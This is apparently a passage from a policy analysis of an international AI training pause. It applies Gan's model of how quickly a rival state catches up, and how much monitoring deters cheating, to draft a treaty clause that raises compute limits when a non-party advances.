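Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster, especially if the smallest site the cap restricts is easy to build. He says his figure assumes the parties cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power.

Four months looks cautious for other reasons. C still has to train its model after the building is finished, which gives A several more weeks or months. The four-month record was probably xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which the company said it set up in 122 days inside a former appliance factory. Few states could match that, and if C took twelve months, A would be free eight months before C could begin training. Finke's figure is reasonable for the case he describes, but it covers only one of the ways C might catch up.

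### Gan's model of the time available

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time a paused country has to respond before a rival catches up, and how that changes during a long pause. An economist at Texas A&M University, he models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it absorbs methods the leader has already developed:

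follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6 per cent in Gan's main case. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to copy. With a constant pace of research a and an initial gap G, it catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's progress at first (δG/a = 4), the formula gives a catch-up time of about twice the original lag, or twelve months for a follower that is six months behind. Gan took both the lag and the twelve-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgement and worked out from them how important diffusion would have to be.

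Gan adds a calculation of how the follower's catch-up time shrinks when both countries pause. Their AI models stay frozen, but each country keeps adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a country needs four times the computing power to double its pace of research at a given level of capability. The later in the pause a follower starts cheating, therefore, the faster it advances. Its catch-up time is 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

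Gan then asks when the two countries would choose to keep such an agreement. In his example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes development. Monitoring produces m findings per month on average, so it catches a cheat within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Two conditions follow:

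- To make cheating unattractive, m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w.
- To be worth its cost of 27m, monitoring must cost each country no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.0556.

Both conditions hold only if the catch-up time, w, is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. It falls to that level at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when a planned 36-month pause has too little time left for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never begins.

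These dates illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and the results are sensitive to the assumed risks. The example assumes lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario used in the rest of his model. With that scenario's risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and the consequences of being caught in the other cases are what discourage countries from trying. A government that fears for its survival might not accept a roughly one-in-three chance of noticing in time. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent at the start would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

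Some lessons for drafters don't depend on the exact numbers. If the follower absorbs the leader's methods half as fast, perhaps because the leader guards them better, its initial catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. This supports keeping the duty to protect weights in force. A verified promise by both countries to do equal safety research extends cooperation from month 18.9 to 25.5 in Gan's example, because it makes the pause more valuable to each. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

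### When the outsider never paused

Gan's model covers two parties that have both stopped, one of which may cheat. His falling catch-up times could also describe a non-party that did no development at first, perhaps for lack of chips, and then began a full-speed programme. A non-party that kept developing from the day A and B paused leaves them less time, because it is catching up while they wait. Six months into the pause, it needs only six more of the original twelve months, whereas a rival that had also paused would need 10.25.

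This assumes that A and B have stopped completely. Under a cap on training compute, their models would still improve, so C would catch up more slowly. In Gan's main case, a leader that devotes 0.86 per cent of its computing power to improving its models, instead of 50 per cent, is never overtaken. This is because the follower's own research is slow and most of its progress comes from copying. Raising the cap slightly might therefore be enough to keep A and B ahead, but their lead would be so small that they would have almost no time to respond if C suddenly sped up.

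### A clause that is fast enough only at first

Suppose that C begins a full-speed programme and the clause works through four stages. The length of each is invented for this example:

- A takes 2 months to detect the programme.
- Experts take 1 month to make a finding.
- The notice period lasts 4 months, as Finke recommends.
- A and B take 2 months to get their chips and staff back into training.

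The total is nine months. If C has been idle and starts on the day A and B pause, it needs twelve months to catch up, so they restart with three months to spare. If C starts at month 24, it needs 5.74 months and catches up more than three months before they restart. On Gan's figures, nine months stops being enough once C's start is delayed to about month 10 or 11, so a notice period that was safe when the parties signed can become unsafe within a year.

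Without any notice period, the other stages take five months, which would still be enough at month 24, with about three weeks to spare. Subtracting those five months from the time available gives the longest notice that the parties could afford:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time if C had been idle | Longest safe notice | Time left if C never paused | Longest safe notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
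| 0 | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 5.3 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 3.6 months | None | None |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 2.1 months | None | None |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.7 months | None | None |

A treaty could shorten the notice period on a schedule like this one, or let experts reset it every few months. It could also let the stages overlap, so that A and B may assemble chips and staff during the notice period. The total would then fall from nine months to seven, which is fast enough until about month 18 against an outsider that had been idle. Inspectors would have to watch these preparations, since they could hide cheating.

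The same notice period should not apply when B cheats. In Gan's example, a two-month delay between discovering a secret advance and restarting already means that cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Adding four months' notice would make the delay six months, and cooperation would not be possible even at the start.

### A draft clause

A clause that combined these ideas might read as follows:

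1. A party with evidence that a non-party has passed the agreed score, or will pass it within six months, shall alert the other parties. They shall meet within five days.
2. From the alert, every party may assemble chips and power for a larger training run, under inspection, but may not begin the run.
3. The joint experts shall report within 30 days. If they do not confirm the alert, the parties shall return the chips to their former use.
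4. If the experts confirm the alert, any party may invoke this article. The training limit then rises for every party after 30 days, or sooner if the experts' latest estimate of catch-up time requires it. The new limit is the experts' estimate of the compute needed to match the non-party's system, up to five times the original limit.
5. No party may release a model trained above the original limit until tests of the non-party's system confirm the finding.
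6. Inspection, incident reporting, the protection of model weights and all other duties continue.
7. The higher limit ends after six months unless the experts confirm the finding again. It also ends if the non-party joins this agreement.
8. When the higher limit ends, the parties shall keep any model trained above the original limit in inspected facilities. They shall not train it further or use its outputs to train other models.

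The clause lets the experts act on a forecast, which makes mistakes more likely. But if they had to wait to test C's finished model, C would already have caught up. Once they confirm the alert, any party may raise the limit without a vote. In a two-party treaty, a vote would give B a veto, and A might respond by withdrawing.

**A real advance.** C, idle until then, obtains enough chips in month 24 and starts a programme that could match A and B's best models in 5.74 months. A detects it in month 26 and alerts B. The experts confirm the alert in month 27 and estimate that A and B need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit rises in month 28, when both have their chips ready, and they restart less than two months before C could match them. If the estimate is too low, as the 1938 estimate of Japan's battleships was, the experts can correct it in their next report.

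**A false alarm.** In month 8 a company in C announces that its new model equals A's best. A sends an alert, and both parties begin assembling chips. The experts test the model over the internet and find it well below the agreed score. After about a month the parties return the chips to their former use, having trained nothing and lost some money.

It would be worse if the experts mistook a data centre that serves C's banks and hospitals for a training site. A and B would then train larger models for up to six months before the relaxation expired. Both would still have those models afterwards, though neither could have released its own because no test had confirmed the finding.

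C, the outsider, decides to join in month 32, after all three states have trained models with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher limit no longer applies to new training runs, and C must admit inspectors. C will probably refuse to sign unless it can keep its model, and A and B will want to keep theirs. An agreement that let all three do so would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers because they tested a weapon before 1967. It would also give a state thinking of joining a reason to build a strong model first.

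### Returning to the old limit

The draft makes the return automatic, so a party that wants to keep the higher limit has to produce new evidence. The nuclear deal with Iran used a similar default. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so an automatic rule can set the parties' obligations without ensuring that great powers comply.

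Trade law offers one way to limit repeated use of the clause. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country may restrict a sudden surge of imports for up to four years, or eight with extensions. It must then normally wait at least two years before restricting the same product again. A fixed wait would be dangerous in an AI agreement, because C might make a real advance during it. The parties could instead require stronger evidence for an alert that comes soon after a false one.

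The harder problem is that models trained under a higher limit still exist after the limit is lowered again. The Washington treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap battleships, and everyone could see whether a ship was gone. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch a company delete its copy but cannot prove that no other exists. The researchers also remember which methods worked, and developers may already have used the model's outputs to train smaller models that comply with the lower limit.

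For these reasons the draft relies on keeping the models in inspected facilities and delaying their release. A model that a few hundred people have used in one building is easier to control than one that thousands of businesses depend on. Without the ban on further training, developers could keep strengthening a model they were supposed to have set aside. These rules limit the damage from a needless relaxation, but A and B would still have stronger models than before and could use them if the agreement failed.

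Even if A and B complied fully with a restored limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they could train more capable models than the limit originally allowed. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and at that rate a 10²⁵ FLOP run would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier. Under their draft, the coalition's technical body can test models trained within the limits to check whether the thresholds need to change, and the parties hold a review conference every three years. A and B would need such tests before the relaxation expired, and they might have to set the new limit below 10²⁵ FLOP.
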